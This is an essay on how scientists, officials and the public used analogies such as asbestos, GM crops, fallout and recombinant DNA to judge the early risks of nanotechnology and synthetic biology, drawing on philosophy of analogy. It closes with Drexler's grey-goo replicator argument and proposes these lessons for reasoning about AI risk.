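# What Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology Teach About Judging Analogies for AI Risk

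## Nanotechnology, synthetic biology and how an argument by analogy works

Nanotechnology is the study and engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, a nanometre being a billionth of a metre. Synthetic biology is the use of engineering methods to design or redesign living things. In the first decade of this century, both fields attracted public money, and both prompted warnings before there was much evidence of harm. The scientists, officials and campaigners who had to weigh those warnings relied largely on analogies. They compared carbon nanotubes to asbestos, the nanotechnology industry to the makers of genetically modified crops just before a public revolt, and synthetic biology to early work on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) or to computer hacking. Some twenty years of experiments and experience now bear on those analogies, so they are worth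 studying for anyone who has to judge analogies about advanced AI, where much of the evidence is still to come.

### Two young technologies

The US government began its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Congress gave it a legal basis in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003. That year the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, argued for a global moratorium. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) mentions numerous calls to stop research and development at least until developers met health and environmental safety conditions. Bosso (2016) describes government-funded efforts to study the environmental, health and safety risks of engineered nanomaterials while the technology was still developing.

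*The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies* (Schwarz-Plaschg, 2018) treats "nanotechnology" as a placeholder for a broad range of technologies. Guston wrote in 2010 that most nanotechnology products then on sale gave little hint of the revolutionary potential that justified the investment. *Living with Uncertainty*, an essay on how to assess the field, similarly observes that most of what engineers had actually made was nanomaterials, and that the dangers of those concerned toxicity. Assessors in those years therefore had to use the same word for questions about a powder that a factory worker might breathe the next week and questions about self-copying machines that nobody knew how to build.

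Synthetic biology got most of its money and attention a little later. The US National Science Foundation set up a research centre for it in 2006. In 2010 J. Craig Venter's institute announced a bacterium controlled by a chemically synthesised genome, and President Obama asked his bioethics commission to review the field. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, describes synthetic biology as a combination of engineering, biology, computer science and chemistry. Its practitioners standardise biological parts and use abstraction, so that a designer can use a part without attending to its inner chemistry. The dangers the OECD lists include engineered organisms that disturb an ecosystem after release, and misuse as more people gain access to DNA synthesis and automated laboratory tools. The European Union, Britain and the United States all now count synthetic biology among their strategic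 or critical technologies.

### Why assessors reached for comparisons

Anyone who looks for a technology's harms early faces the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his 1980 formulation. While a technology is young, people could still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". People learn a technology's effects through wide use, which also builds up the factories, habits and interested parties that obstruct change. For example, the law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up.

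The strongest reading of the Collingridge dilemma is that control is hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects that reading because industrial democracies have cut a good deal of pollution over the last forty years and kept many new technologies tolerably safe. They managed this partly because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process may emit a known pollutant, and chemists can work out where the pollutant will go without understanding the process. As the article puts it, innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Control has gone worse where the mechanism of harm was itself new, where the size of the risk depended on how people and politics would respond, and where the technology was a diffuse and weakly defined set of capabilities. Nanotechnology belonged partly to both groups, because fibres in the lung do harm in a familiar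 way but nanotechnology as a whole is a very diffuse set of capabilities.

This explains much of the appeal of a comparison. To say that nanotubes are like asbestos is to claim that they would cause harm in a way we already understand. If the claim is right, assessors can use a century of knowledge about asbestos before any nanotube worker falls ill, and the dilemma becomes less severe. If it is wrong, they become more confident without learning anything. Collingridge allowed for this kind of reasoning. On Genus and Stirling's reading, the knowledge people need to avoid big mistakes may be knowledge about a class of similar decisions, even when they still lack working knowledge of the technology in front of them. His other remedies require less foresight. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to manage how a technology becomes entrenched, and a system of many small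 units is easier to change than one with a few very large units. These measures also reduce the harm done by choosing the wrong comparison.

### Anticipatory governance

The 2003 Act required social research alongside the laboratory work, as well as regular public input. The National Science Foundation responded by funding two university centres from 2005 to 2010, with $6.2 million for Arizona State University and $5 million for the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Arizona group made *anticipatory governance* its central idea. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) defines it as people's collective ability to imagine, criticise and so shape the issues that new technologies raise. Guston's later article *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) describes a broad capacity across society to act on many kinds of input and manage such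 technologies "while such management is still possible". This condition reflects Collingridge's dilemma, since it implies that society has to act before a technology becomes too established to control.

Guston separates anticipation from prediction. He traces "anticipation" to the Latin for taking hold of something beforehand, and he wants people to deliberate over several plausible futures instead of acting on one forecast. The Arizona centre's own reports sort the work of the centre (CNS-ASU) into foresight, engagement with various publics, and the integration of social science with laboratory research.

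Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, describes how a project called NanoFutures practised foresight. A team wrote ten technical descriptions of future products, drawing on scientific papers, popular science and science fiction. One product was a brain chip that feeds in information while its owner rests. Another was the "barless prison", in which guards inject prisoners with a drug that a radio signal activates if they cross a boundary. The descriptions read like technical sales literature and left out all social consequences, so that readers would supply their own. Scientists then looked for technical reasons why each product could not work. They also drew up roadmaps of the research still to do and suggested search terms, which colleagues at Georgia Tech ran against about 4,700 publications. Selin admits that scientists were hard to recruit and that the vetting may seem deficient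 as science. She argues that it is better than the usual alternative, in which one technically trained person makes an ungrounded prediction of what more funding in his or her own area will do for society.

For engagement, the centre ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum in the spring of 2008. Lay panels in six places across the United States deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement, following the model of the Danish consensus conference. For integration, the Socio-Technical Integration Research project trained ten doctoral students to work alongside scientists and engineers in twenty laboratory studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Guston reports that the citizens reached discerning judgments and that some laboratories changed their practice. He led the centre, so this is the organisers' account of their own work, but he acknowledges reasonable concerns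 about the forum's online sessions and the demands on participants.

The Arizona group asked for about $13 million, and when it received less than half, it dropped two of its four research themes, including environmental health and safety. Its scenes of the future were about brain chips and bionic eyes, while the nanotechnology on sale was mostly coatings and powders. Other researchers studied the toxicity with separate public funding, but a programme meant to look ahead had set aside, for lack of money, the one danger for which a well-documented older case existed. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* answers other critics, who object that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern, that the public knows next to nothing about it, and that social scientists who work so close to the laboratory become complicit in its hubris.

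The idea has lasted beyond the centre's first grant. In 2024 the OECD published a framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies. It has five elements, including foresight and early engagement, and OECD expert groups have chosen synthetic biology as a priority for putting it into practice. But neither the idea nor the framework gives assessors a way to judge whether a particular comparison is good. That requires examining how arguments by analogy are put together.

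### The parts of an argument by analogy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an argument by analogy starts from known similarities between a source and a target. It then concludes that because the source has some further feature, the target has that feature too, or one like it. The further feature is the *borrowed property*, and the form of the argument doesn't guarantee that the target has it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit them. Earth is the source here, the other planets are the targets, and life is the borrowed property.

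John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an argument by analogy in 1921, and in 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse arranged them in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The *positive analogy* is the features both are known to have. The *negative analogy* is the known differences. The *neutral analogy* is everything known about the source but not yet established for the target. The borrowed property starts out on the neutral list, which is long for a new technology. A known difference that bears on the borrowed property is a *disanalogy*. Other differences can be ignored, although people seldom ignore them in public arguments.

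The strength of an analogy depends almost entirely on whether the similarities are relevant to the conclusion, rather than on how many there are. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable, and textbooks still teach that more similarities make a stronger analogy. But *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* argues that two objects may share many properties without giving any support to the idea that they share another specific one, unless the arguer adds further premises. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives an absurd example. "Has the same colour as", among swans, and "is congruent with", among line segments, are relations with the same logical properties. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

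Cognitive scientists have a subtler standard. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which two sets of elements share the same system of relations, whether or not the elements look alike. This rules out merely superficial resemblance, but a close structural match can still mislead. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But the argument is weaker for Mars today, because cold works against life and the warmer Mars was probably the better place for it.

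Hesse looked at the relations within each column as well as the similarities across them. She required the shared features to be causally related to the borrowed property in the source, and she ruled out any analogy whose target is known to lack an essential part of that causal relation. Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks this is on the right track but too strict. His counterexample is Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve features that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its crooked path and sulphurous smell, and guessed that lightning too would be drawn to metal points. Franklin knew of no cause linking the twelve features to this attraction, but a strong correlation was enough to support his guess.

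Bartha's 2010 model therefore sets two conditions. *Prior association* requires a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the borrowed property. This connection may be a cause, a correlation or, in mathematics, a proof. *Potential for generalization* requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical disanalogy that would prevent it.

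### Two fibres

Suppose doctors know that a certain mineral fibre injures the lungs of people who breathe it, and a manufacturer brings out two new fibres, A and B.

| | Known harmful fibre | New fibre A | New fibre B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | grey | grey | black |
| Price and origin | cheap, from a mine | cheap, from a mine | costly, from a laboratory |
| Length | long | short | long |
| Durability in the body | years | days | years |
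| Injures the lung | yes | ? | ? |

The argument from colour is that A may be harmful because it is grey, like the known harmful fibre. Its supporters can add price and origin to the list of similarities, while the argument about B relies only on length and durability. Those two properties, however, help explain how the known fibre causes harm. Cells in the lung engulf small particles and carry them away. A fibre thin enough to reach the deep lung may still be too long for a cell to engulf, and if it also does not dissolve, it stays there and keeps the surrounding tissue inflamed. Colour plays no part in this process. Only the argument about B therefore meets the demand for a prior association, however many similarities A has to the known fibre.

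Colour was informative in the asbestos trade because blue, brown and white asbestos are different minerals, and the white kind breaks down faster in the lung than the others. Bartha's model allows for this correlation, since a correlation can count as a prior association. But colour was correlated with durability in asbestos because it was correlated with the mineral, and there is no reason to expect a similar correlation in the target, carbon nanotubes.

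The comparison between B and the known fibre can fail too. If B curls into tight balls that a cell can engulf, the curling is a disanalogy, even if the fibre is long when stretched out. B's different chemistry counts against the comparison only if the known fibre's chemistry did some of the damage. Establishing whether real carbon nanotubes behave like B requires animal experiments and studies of workers, however carefully the argument is constructed.

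### What a good analogy entitles anyone to conclude

The philosopher John Norton takes that last point much further in *The Material Theory of Induction*. He collects analogies that looked strong and failed. Depressions on the moon looked like seas. Heat flowed from hot places to cold ones like a fluid, so physicists thought it was a substance that nothing could create or destroy. Light moved in waves, as sound does, so they supposed that a medium, the ether, must carry it. Merely requiring a causal connection would have caught none of these errors, because each analogy had a plausible causal story. People found the errors when they learned more about the moon, heat and light. Norton concludes that no general scheme separates good analogies from bad ones, and that an inference is always justified by some particular fact about the case.

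The encyclopedia replies that this leaves assessors without useful criteria whenever the licensing fact is unclear, as it usually is with a new technology. In practice, the two views are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Bartha's conditions identify what to ask about a comparison, which is what connects the shared features to the borrowed property and whether that connection holds in the new case. Norton is right that only evidence about the new case can answer this.

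How strong an analogy must be also depends on how much the arguer is claiming. "Plausible" can mean that a conclusion is likely to some degree or that it deserves investigation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping the two apart. Franklin was claiming the second when he ended his list of resemblances with "Let the experiment be made". A warning that a new fibre may act like asbestos needs only a modest positive analogy to justify a study in rats, but a much stronger one to justify saying that the fibre will kill people. The same standard applies to reassuring comparisons. Anyone who says that a new technique will prove harmless because an earlier one did has to show what made the earlier one safe and that the new one shares it.

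### Hazard, risk and four ways a fear can turn out

If the argument about fibre B holds, B is a *hazard*, meaning it can cause harm. *Risk* is how likely that harm is, given people's actual exposure. Fibre B is the same hazard whether it is set in the resin of a tennis racket or handled as loose powder in a bagging room, but the risks are very different. Analogies tend to include the hazard but omit the exposure. The word "asbestos" brings a large death toll to mind, but that toll came from decades of heavy exposure among miners, shipbuilders and insulation workers as well as from the mineral itself. We can't infer from a nanotube's shape how many people will breathe one in.

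In hindsight, a fear can be classed as borne out, refuted, averted or untested. It is *borne out* if the harm happened or researchers showed that its mechanism works. Tumours in rats that inhaled B would be enough, though they would establish the hazard and give little indication of the size of the risk to people. The fear is *refuted* if researchers showed that the mechanism does not work, for instance because B dissolves within days. It is *averted* if the mechanism was real but precautions prevented the harm, as when a factory seals its production line and nobody falls ill. It is *untested* if the conditions for the harm never arose, perhaps because no company ever made B in quantity. Mortality statistics look the same whether a fear was refuted, averted or untested, so the fact that an old scare "came to nothing" is no evidence about the next one until somebody establishes which of the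 three it was.

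## How early assessors of nanotechnology chose their comparisons

People who wanted public money for nanotechnology made the first comparisons that influenced policy. In the founding report of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative (2000), officials wrote that nanotechnology could affect people's health, wealth and lives at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers combined. Two years later Austria's council for research and technology, which also wanted a national programme, expected an impact like that of information and communication technologies over the previous decade. Schwarz-Plaschg compares the two passages and concludes that both served to create excitement and justify funding. Both compare only the size of the technologies' effects on society, and neither gives a reason why nanotechnology's effect should be as large.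 Microelectronics had its effect because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, which made computing cheaper each time, but nobody could point to one such process for nanotechnology, a field that ranged from paint to cancer drugs.

Comparisons with past harms followed about three years later. The historian McCray, in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1*, reports that few if any policymakers raised environmental concerns when the initiative began. The US government allocated $464 million to nanotechnology in fiscal year 2001, and less than 1% of it went to the Environmental Protection Agency. By 2003 officials could no longer ignore the subject. McCray traces the change to popular culture and activism rather than to laboratory findings. The computer scientist Bill Joy had published an essay on self-replicating machines, Michael Crichton had written a bestselling novel about a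 predatory swarm of them, and the ETC Group had published a hostile report. In McCray's view, none of these was about a specific technology that already existed. People therefore had to work out which part of nanotechnology the alarm applied to after it had been raised.

### Four definitions and four sources

McCray did this research with Roger Eardley-Pryor, then a graduate student. In *Take a Little Risk?*, they observe that earlier controversies gave both supporters and opponents of nanotechnology examples to use. Their main finding is that people's choice of example depended on how they defined nanotechnology. The term had no agreed meaning, so anyone who wanted to regulate the field first had to define it. Each definition emphasized some features of the field, those features brought to mind a particular older case, and that case came with a policy. McCray works through four examples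 in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2*.

| Definition of nanotechnology | Source | Borrowed property | Policy it suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| An industry that releases novel products, as seed companies released modified organisms | Genetically modified (GM) crops | The public turns against it | Early public engagement |
| A new kind of material | Asbestos | It injures people who breathe it | Toxicity studies, workplace controls, stronger chemicals law |
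| An invisible global threat | Radioactive fallout | It spreads before anyone has weighed the danger | A ban |
| A set of laboratory techniques | Recombinant DNA | Scientists can contain the risk by agreed practice | Research guidelines |

The chemist Vicki Colvin brought the comparison with GM crops to Congress in April 2003, and it was the most popular of the four comparisons among scholars. In *Settling into the midstream?* (2016), Bosso reviewed nearly 90 papers on nanotechnology and governance from 2003 to 2013. He found repeated references to GM crops in the earliest papers, usually as the story of an ill-informed public that had lashed out at a promising technology. People who described the problem that way proposed to educate the public. From about 2006 the papers turned to gaps in safety research and regulation, and after 2010 to voluntary rules and trial and error. McCray thinks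 the comparison with GM crops was rhetorically powerful, but that the two technologies had more differences than similarities.

Asbestos was a natural comparison for anyone who thought of nanotechnology as a kind of material. Carbon nanotubes are long and thin like asbestos fibres, which prompted a great deal of toxicology research. McCray also draws a legal lesson from asbestos. The EPA tried to ban asbestos outright, but in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown that it was the "least burdensome" way to control the danger. If the agency could not ban asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act after decades of evidence, it was unlikely to succeed in banning a new fibre with much less evidence against it. That argument would hold even if nanotubes proved harmless, because it depends on the weakness of the statute, which covered both materials.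 (Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.)

The comparison with fallout is the weakest of the four as an argument about harm. Between 1945 and 1980 governments exploded hundreds of nuclear devices in the open air, and the debris circled the planet. In 2003 Congressman David Wu of Oregon brought up the 1963 treaty that ended most such tests, praising it as international cooperation and also describing it as "nothing but a ban on experimentation". Fallout and engineered nanoparticles are both too small to see, but fallout does harm because it emits radiation, not because it is invisible. McCray makes a better comparison, based on the order of events. Governments spread fallout around the world before anyone had fully considered the risks, and companies were now distributing new particles in the same way. This is a fair reason to study the particles early, but a much weaker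 reason to ban them. A ban makes sense for fallout because radiation is known to be harmful.

People who saw nanotechnology as a set of laboratory practices favored the comparison with recombinant DNA. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their recombinant DNA experiments until the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines, and a profitable industry followed. McCray notes that entrepreneurs in particular liked this precedent, since guidelines are milder than laws. Unlike regulations, the guidelines bind only scientists who take federal money. That limit is also a drawback of the comparison, because similar guidelines for nanotechnology might not have covered privately funded research.

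McCray presents the definition as the first step and the policy as the last, but his examples fit the opposite order about as well. An entrepreneur who already prefers guidelines has a motive to describe nanotechnology as a set of techniques, and a campaigner who already wants a moratorium has a motive to describe it as a global threat. McCray says that the ETC Group's report reflected a larger agenda of restricting corporate power. A few episodes from hearings and campaigns can't settle whether the definition or the policy came first. They do show that people tended to put forward a definition, a source and a policy together, so agreeing to someone's definition meant conceding much of their argument.

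In 2011 the risk scientist Andrew Maynard argued that regulators should stop looking for a precise definition of nanomaterials, which would get in the way of good regulation, and look instead for the points at which a material goes from conventional to risky. The European Commission and Health Canada still published official definitions later that year. McCray advises using several well-chosen analogies together, since no single one fits every case. This makes sense when each analogy applies to a different part of the field, such as a factory's powder or a laboratory's methods, because the precedents then don't contradict each other.

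### A warning about false analogies

Officials at the time worried about bad comparisons. In December 2003 the National Nanotechnology Initiative held a workshop in Arlington, Virginia, on the technology's effects on society. One panel wrote two scenarios for the next ten to twenty years, a smooth transition and a rough one, and cited GM organisms, stem cells and nuclear power as past examples of rough transitions. It called for research comparing nanotechnology with them. In the same paragraph, the panel warned that policymakers and leaders of social movements might respond to nanotechnology "not as it actually is, but in terms of false analogies", which it called one of the "more disturbing possibilities".

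The panel suggested a way to look for good analogies, though it did not say how to recognise false ones. It thought that history, which shows how earlier technologies turned out, could be more powerful when combined with direct observation in laboratories, which shows what the new technology is, and that the same was true in reverse. Researchers using this method would establish the facts about the target before picking a source, whereas in most of McCray's examples people picked a source after settling on only a general description of the target.

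The first panel was also selective about who might be misled. The disturbing possibility it described involved regulators and activists, and it did not mention investors or funding agencies that might act on a flattering comparison. The same workshop's panel on the economy compared nanotechnology to the car, which ruined most buggy makers and stables but clearly benefited society as a whole. The panel added that it knew of no case in which society would have been better off postponing an innovation because of its transitional costs. This is also an argument by analogy, which assumes that the economy would adjust to nanotechnology as it did to earlier innovations. It may well be right about jobs and wages, but it has no bearing on whether a new material is toxic.

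### Present particles before distant machines

The British government had commissioned its own assessment in June 2003, when newspapers were full of stories about runaway machines. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, the national academies for science and engineering, published it in July 2004 as *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*. They discussed self-replicating machines in a short annex, where they found no evidence that anyone would build them in the foreseeable future. They devoted most of their safety discussion to manufactured particles and tubes that laboratories and factories were already handling.

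To assess manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes, the academies could draw on long-standing research on workers who breathed quartz and asbestos, and on city dwellers who breathed the fine particles in polluted air. They thought that nanotubes, because of their shape, might be toxic in the way asbestos is. They also reported early studies suggesting that nanotubes, unlike asbestos, did not readily get into the air as single fibres. Based on both points, and without assuming that nanotubes cause cancer, they advised laboratories and factories to treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous and to limit exposure until toxicologists knew more.

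The academies prioritised a comparison that researchers could test soon, about materials that people might already be breathing. This is a sensible way to divide a research budget, but it is not evidence about the more distant fear, so the academies needed a separate argument to set that fear aside. Bosso later generalised their approach. He expected nanotechnology's dangers in our lifetimes to be familiar ones, so regulators would not need to wait for proof that something is unique.

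### A set of past cases instead of one

Some assessors used several comparisons instead of one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Getting Nanotechnology Right the First Time* cites asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), DDT, leaded gasoline and PCBs to argue that a useful product is not necessarily a safe one. This is a modest claim, and any one of the examples is enough to prove it. But the list does not make it more likely that a particular nanomaterial is dangerous, since one could write an equally long list of useful products that turned out to be safe.

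Steffen Foss Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark, Maynard and two colleagues made a more ambitious attempt in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2008. They started from *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study the European Environment Agency published in 2001. Its contributors reviewed fourteen case histories of hazards, among them asbestos, PCBs and the gases that damage the ozone layer, and asked why governments had been slow to act on early signs of trouble. The agency drew twelve lessons from these cases, including looking for blind spots in scientific knowledge, keeping regulators independent of interested parties, using what lay people know, and acting on reasonable grounds for concern instead of analysing without end.

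Hansen and colleagues used the twelve lessons as a checklist for nanotechnology. They concluded that people in the field were doing some things right but were "still in danger of repeating old, and potentially costly, mistakes", according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' statement *Nanotechnology* (2008), released with the paper. The same government organisations often both promoted and regulated nanotechnology. Weak strategies for risk research left critical safety questions without clear answers. Barriers between disciplines and institutions hindered joint work, and the public was not fully involved.

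This comparison rests on a way that institutions fail. An agency with a stake in a product's success has a reason to discount bad news about it, whether the product is a refrigerant or a nanotube, so the differences in chemistry that could undermine the asbestos comparison matter much less here. The pattern also recurred across very different substances, which supports the comparison better than a single case could. Critics could check the claims about nanotechnology in 2008 by looking at organisation charts and budgets, without waiting twenty years for disease statistics.

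The European agency chose fourteen histories in which people acted late on early warnings, mostly after serious damage had occurred. Readers can learn from them how institutions behave when a danger is real, but not how often early warnings are right, just as doctors can't learn a test's rate of false alarms by studying only patients who have the disease. Someone who reads all fourteen may get the impression that warnings usually prove correct, but that impression would come from how the agency selected them.

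The approach was still in use in 2013, when Hansen, Maynard and colleagues reused parts of the 2008 paper word for word in *Nanotechnology*, a chapter of the agency's second volume of lessons. They open by calling nanotechnology the latest in a long series of technologies that people have heralded as the start of a new era of prosperity. The promoters of 2000 had compared nanotechnology to a few great successes, whereas the chapter places it in the much larger class of technologies about which people made such promises.

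### One source, several arguments

Laypeople also reasoned this way. Schwarz-Plaschg worked on a University of Vienna project that ran four discussion groups with members of the public. In the group on food made with nanotechnology, she counts eleven main uses of analogy. Participants brought up nuclear energy because experts in the 1970s had contradicted one another about radioactive material. They mentioned asbestos, X-rays and mobile phones as technologies whose long-term risks nobody had understood or properly studied, and medicine as a model of strict regulation.

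GM food accounted for five of the eleven, and each time participants used it to make a different point:

- Companies had sold GM food with the promise that it was good for people, and such promises would be no more acceptable for nanofood.
- Only producers would benefit.
- Consumers would reject nanofood if it carried a label, as they had rejected labelled GM food.
- The rules for labelling GM food had flaws, and similar rules for nanotechnology would be meaningless.
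- Society might reject nanofood altogether.

Participants were drawing at least five analogies from GM food, and each needs its own evidence, so they shouldn't be judged together as "the GM analogy." For example, company accounts and farm incomes could show who profited from GM food, but not whether shoppers read labels. The third and fourth points also conflict, because labels that cause a product to fail are not meaningless.

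People also drew different lessons from GM crops in different settings. European policy papers treated the public revolt against GM crops as a failure that officials should not repeat, and used it to justify funding for public engagement. Schwarz-Plaschg finds that lay people in these engagement exercises tend to see the revolt as a success, in which citizens resisted powerful companies and governments. Both groups infer from GM crops that the public may reject nanotechnology, but they disagree about whether that would be bad. Evidence about how closely nanotechnology resembles GM crops will not resolve that disagreement.

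### A panel in Vienna

Schwarz-Plaschg also prints part of a 2012 public debate that closed a nanotechnology project for students aged about seventeen. The moderator asked how far the fascination with nanotechnology resembled the early fascination with radioactivity. A politician from a government ministry answered that the two were not comparable, because nanotechnology had many more uses and society was assessing it much better. A consumer organisation's representative also found the comparison poor and proposed asbestos instead, because the fibres were similar. The representative said that people had noticed lung disease from asbestos around 1900, but the law did not ban it until 1990. Two students defended the comparison with radioactivity, and a third brought up thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects around 1960.

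The industry representative called the comparison with radioactivity misleading, arguing that risk assessment had advanced a great deal and that nanotechnology was "nothing new" because food companies had used it since the 1960s. The politician then accepted thalidomide as "a great example" because regulators had learned so much from it and improved their licensing systems, but added that nobody could guarantee that nothing similar would happen again.

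Schwarz-Plaschg points out that each person's choice of comparison matched their position. The students and the consumer representative wanted more testing and picked cases of delayed harm. The industry representative wanted to calm people and denied that there was anything new to compare. The politician used thalidomide to show that the state had improved and to limit the blame if something went wrong.

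Some of the replies are better arguments than others. Nanotechnology does have more uses than radioactivity, but that doesn't show the uses are safe, and the consumer representative counted the wide range of effects as part of the problem. The reply that risk assessment has improved does raise a relevant difference. Asbestos and thalidomide did so much damage partly because nobody required the tests that would have exposed them, so a world with better tests should catch more such dangers. It would catch any dangers of nanomaterials only if companies were running suitable tests on them, and the panel left open whether they were. The "nothing new" reply is hard to reconcile with the funding documents of 2000 and 2002, which had promised a transformation of civilisation. If the products people worry about are the same ones regulators have known since the 1960s, they can hardly be the source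 of that transformation.

### What makes a comparison persuasive

Schwarz-Plaschg argues that an analogy can win acceptance without being logically valid or based on scientific evidence. She stresses the speaker's standing and the audience's shared memory. Standing matters because an audience that can't check a comparison has to decide whom to trust, and the promotional analogies of 2000 came from people who already had power. A speaker also needs a case that the audience knows and already interprets in roughly the same way, which is why the same few (asbestos, thalidomide, nuclear power, GM food) keep returning. National history also matters, because people in a discussion group may have little in common except the country they live in.

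This helps explain why nobody in Vienna mentioned airborne quartz dust. The British academies used it as a close relative of the asbestos case, but it has no place in public memory. If Schwarz-Plaschg is right, assessors who rely on whatever comes to mind will draw on a small and unrepresentative sample of the past, mostly famous disasters and successes. They will miss technologies that caused moderate trouble, or that frightened people and then proved uneventful. Her evidence is a handful of documents and transcripts that she selected to illustrate a theory. They show that people use analogies in this way, but they don't measure how much a famous source or a trusted speaker changes anyone's opinion.

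### Motive and accuracy

A sceptic who concludes that these comparisons are just weapons, and that there is no point asking which are true, is partly right. A motivated speaker's choice of comparison is almost no evidence of how dangerous a material is. If a campaigner would compare a new material to asbestos whether or not it was dangerous, hearing the comparison should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, because the remark is equally likely in both cases. The same applies to a trade association that would reject the comparison in either case.

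The reasons a speaker gives for a comparison can be judged separately from the speaker's motives. A laboratory can check whether nanotubes are long, thin and durable with a microscope and a dish of simulated lung fluid, and the result will be the same whoever suggested the experiment. The consumer representative in Vienna, who had an interest in alarming people, gave a reason of this kind, and so did the industry representative, who had an interest in calming them and cited improved risk assessment. Dismissing either claim because of its origin would confuse why someone chose a comparison with whether it holds.

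A speaker's motive for choosing a comparison matters more when there are many to choose from. The essay *Narratives for Nanotech* suggests atomic energy, space science, cold fusion, stem cell research, environmental clean-ups and GM foods as guides to how Americans might react to nanotechnology. Anyone who searches such a list for a story with the ending they want will find one, so the ending proves very little. A comparison deserves more weight if the speaker picked the source for its mechanism and would have had to accept whatever outcome it had.

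In March 2010, a news series attacked the US government for neglecting the dangers of nanoparticles. The office that coordinates federal nanotechnology replied that an "essentially theoretical risk" had to be balanced against growth and jobs. Bosso points out that people had made the same argument about synthetic pesticides in 1947 and recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and he regards this as a bad sign. The pesticide case supports him, since evidence of long-term harm accumulated over the next two decades, but recombinant DNA did not produce a comparable record of harm. Officials make this argument both about technologies that turn out to be seriously harmful and about ones that don't, so their use of it doesn't help predict which nanotechnology will be.

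Comparisons made by people who stand to gain from them can lead to the evidence that tests them. Schwarz-Plaschg credits prominent scientists who invoked asbestos and CFCs with winning money for research on the risks of nanoparticles. Federal spending on such research rose from $34.8 million in fiscal year 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, which was still only about 5% of the $1.7 billion that the government spent on nanotechnology that year. Toxicologists had an obvious stake in the larger budget, but they then had to test nanotubes in animals, and their need for funding could not change how a rat's lungs reacted. The promise that nanotechnology would outdo microelectronics and three other technologies together brought in far more money, but no comparable experiment could have shown it to be wrong.

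## Self-replicating machines: a fear tested by argument

*Grey goo* is the imagined runaway of self-copying nanoscale machines that consume living matter. Toxicologists could use real nanotubes to check the comparison with asbestos in rats, but nobody had built a self-copying nanoscale machine. People had to test this fear with calculations and arguments, which settled more of it than one might expect.

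### Drexler's sum

The fear comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler proposed *assemblers*, molecular machines that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together in chosen positions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the design at length. An assembler looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, and conveyors bring in energy and groups of atoms, which the arm adds to an unfinished structure. With a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer, the system could copy all its own parts, including the tape. Drexler called such a system a *replicator*.

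He estimated its speed from two comparisons. A fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules per second. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm could swing about fifty million times faster, so he thought a million movements per second would be slow. He estimated that all the parts contained fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A bacterium takes about as long to divide under good conditions.

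If every machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and every copy does the same, there are 2^(t/1,000) machines after *t* seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, which produce about 68.7 billion machines. If only the first machine made copies, it would make 36 in that time. A machine of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so the population would weigh a tonne after about 66 doublings, or 18 hours. It would outweigh the Earth after about 138 doublings, or 38 hours.

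Drexler discusses grey goo itself in two paragraphs and a note in a later chapter, where he compares replicators directly with living things. He wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might out-compete real ones, blow about like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. He added that this could begin with "a simple laboratory accident". Bacteria are the source of this analogy, replicators are the target, and the borrowed property is uncontrolled spread through the living world.

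### What the sum leaves out

Drexler's calculation applies equally to real bacteria. A bacterium that divided every 1,000 seconds would have 68.7 billion descendants after ten hours, and they would outweigh the Earth within days. Bacteria have had billions of years to do this but haven't, because they run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten. A short copying time therefore isn't enough to make a replicator dangerous. There must also be some reason to think that the machines would escape these limits.

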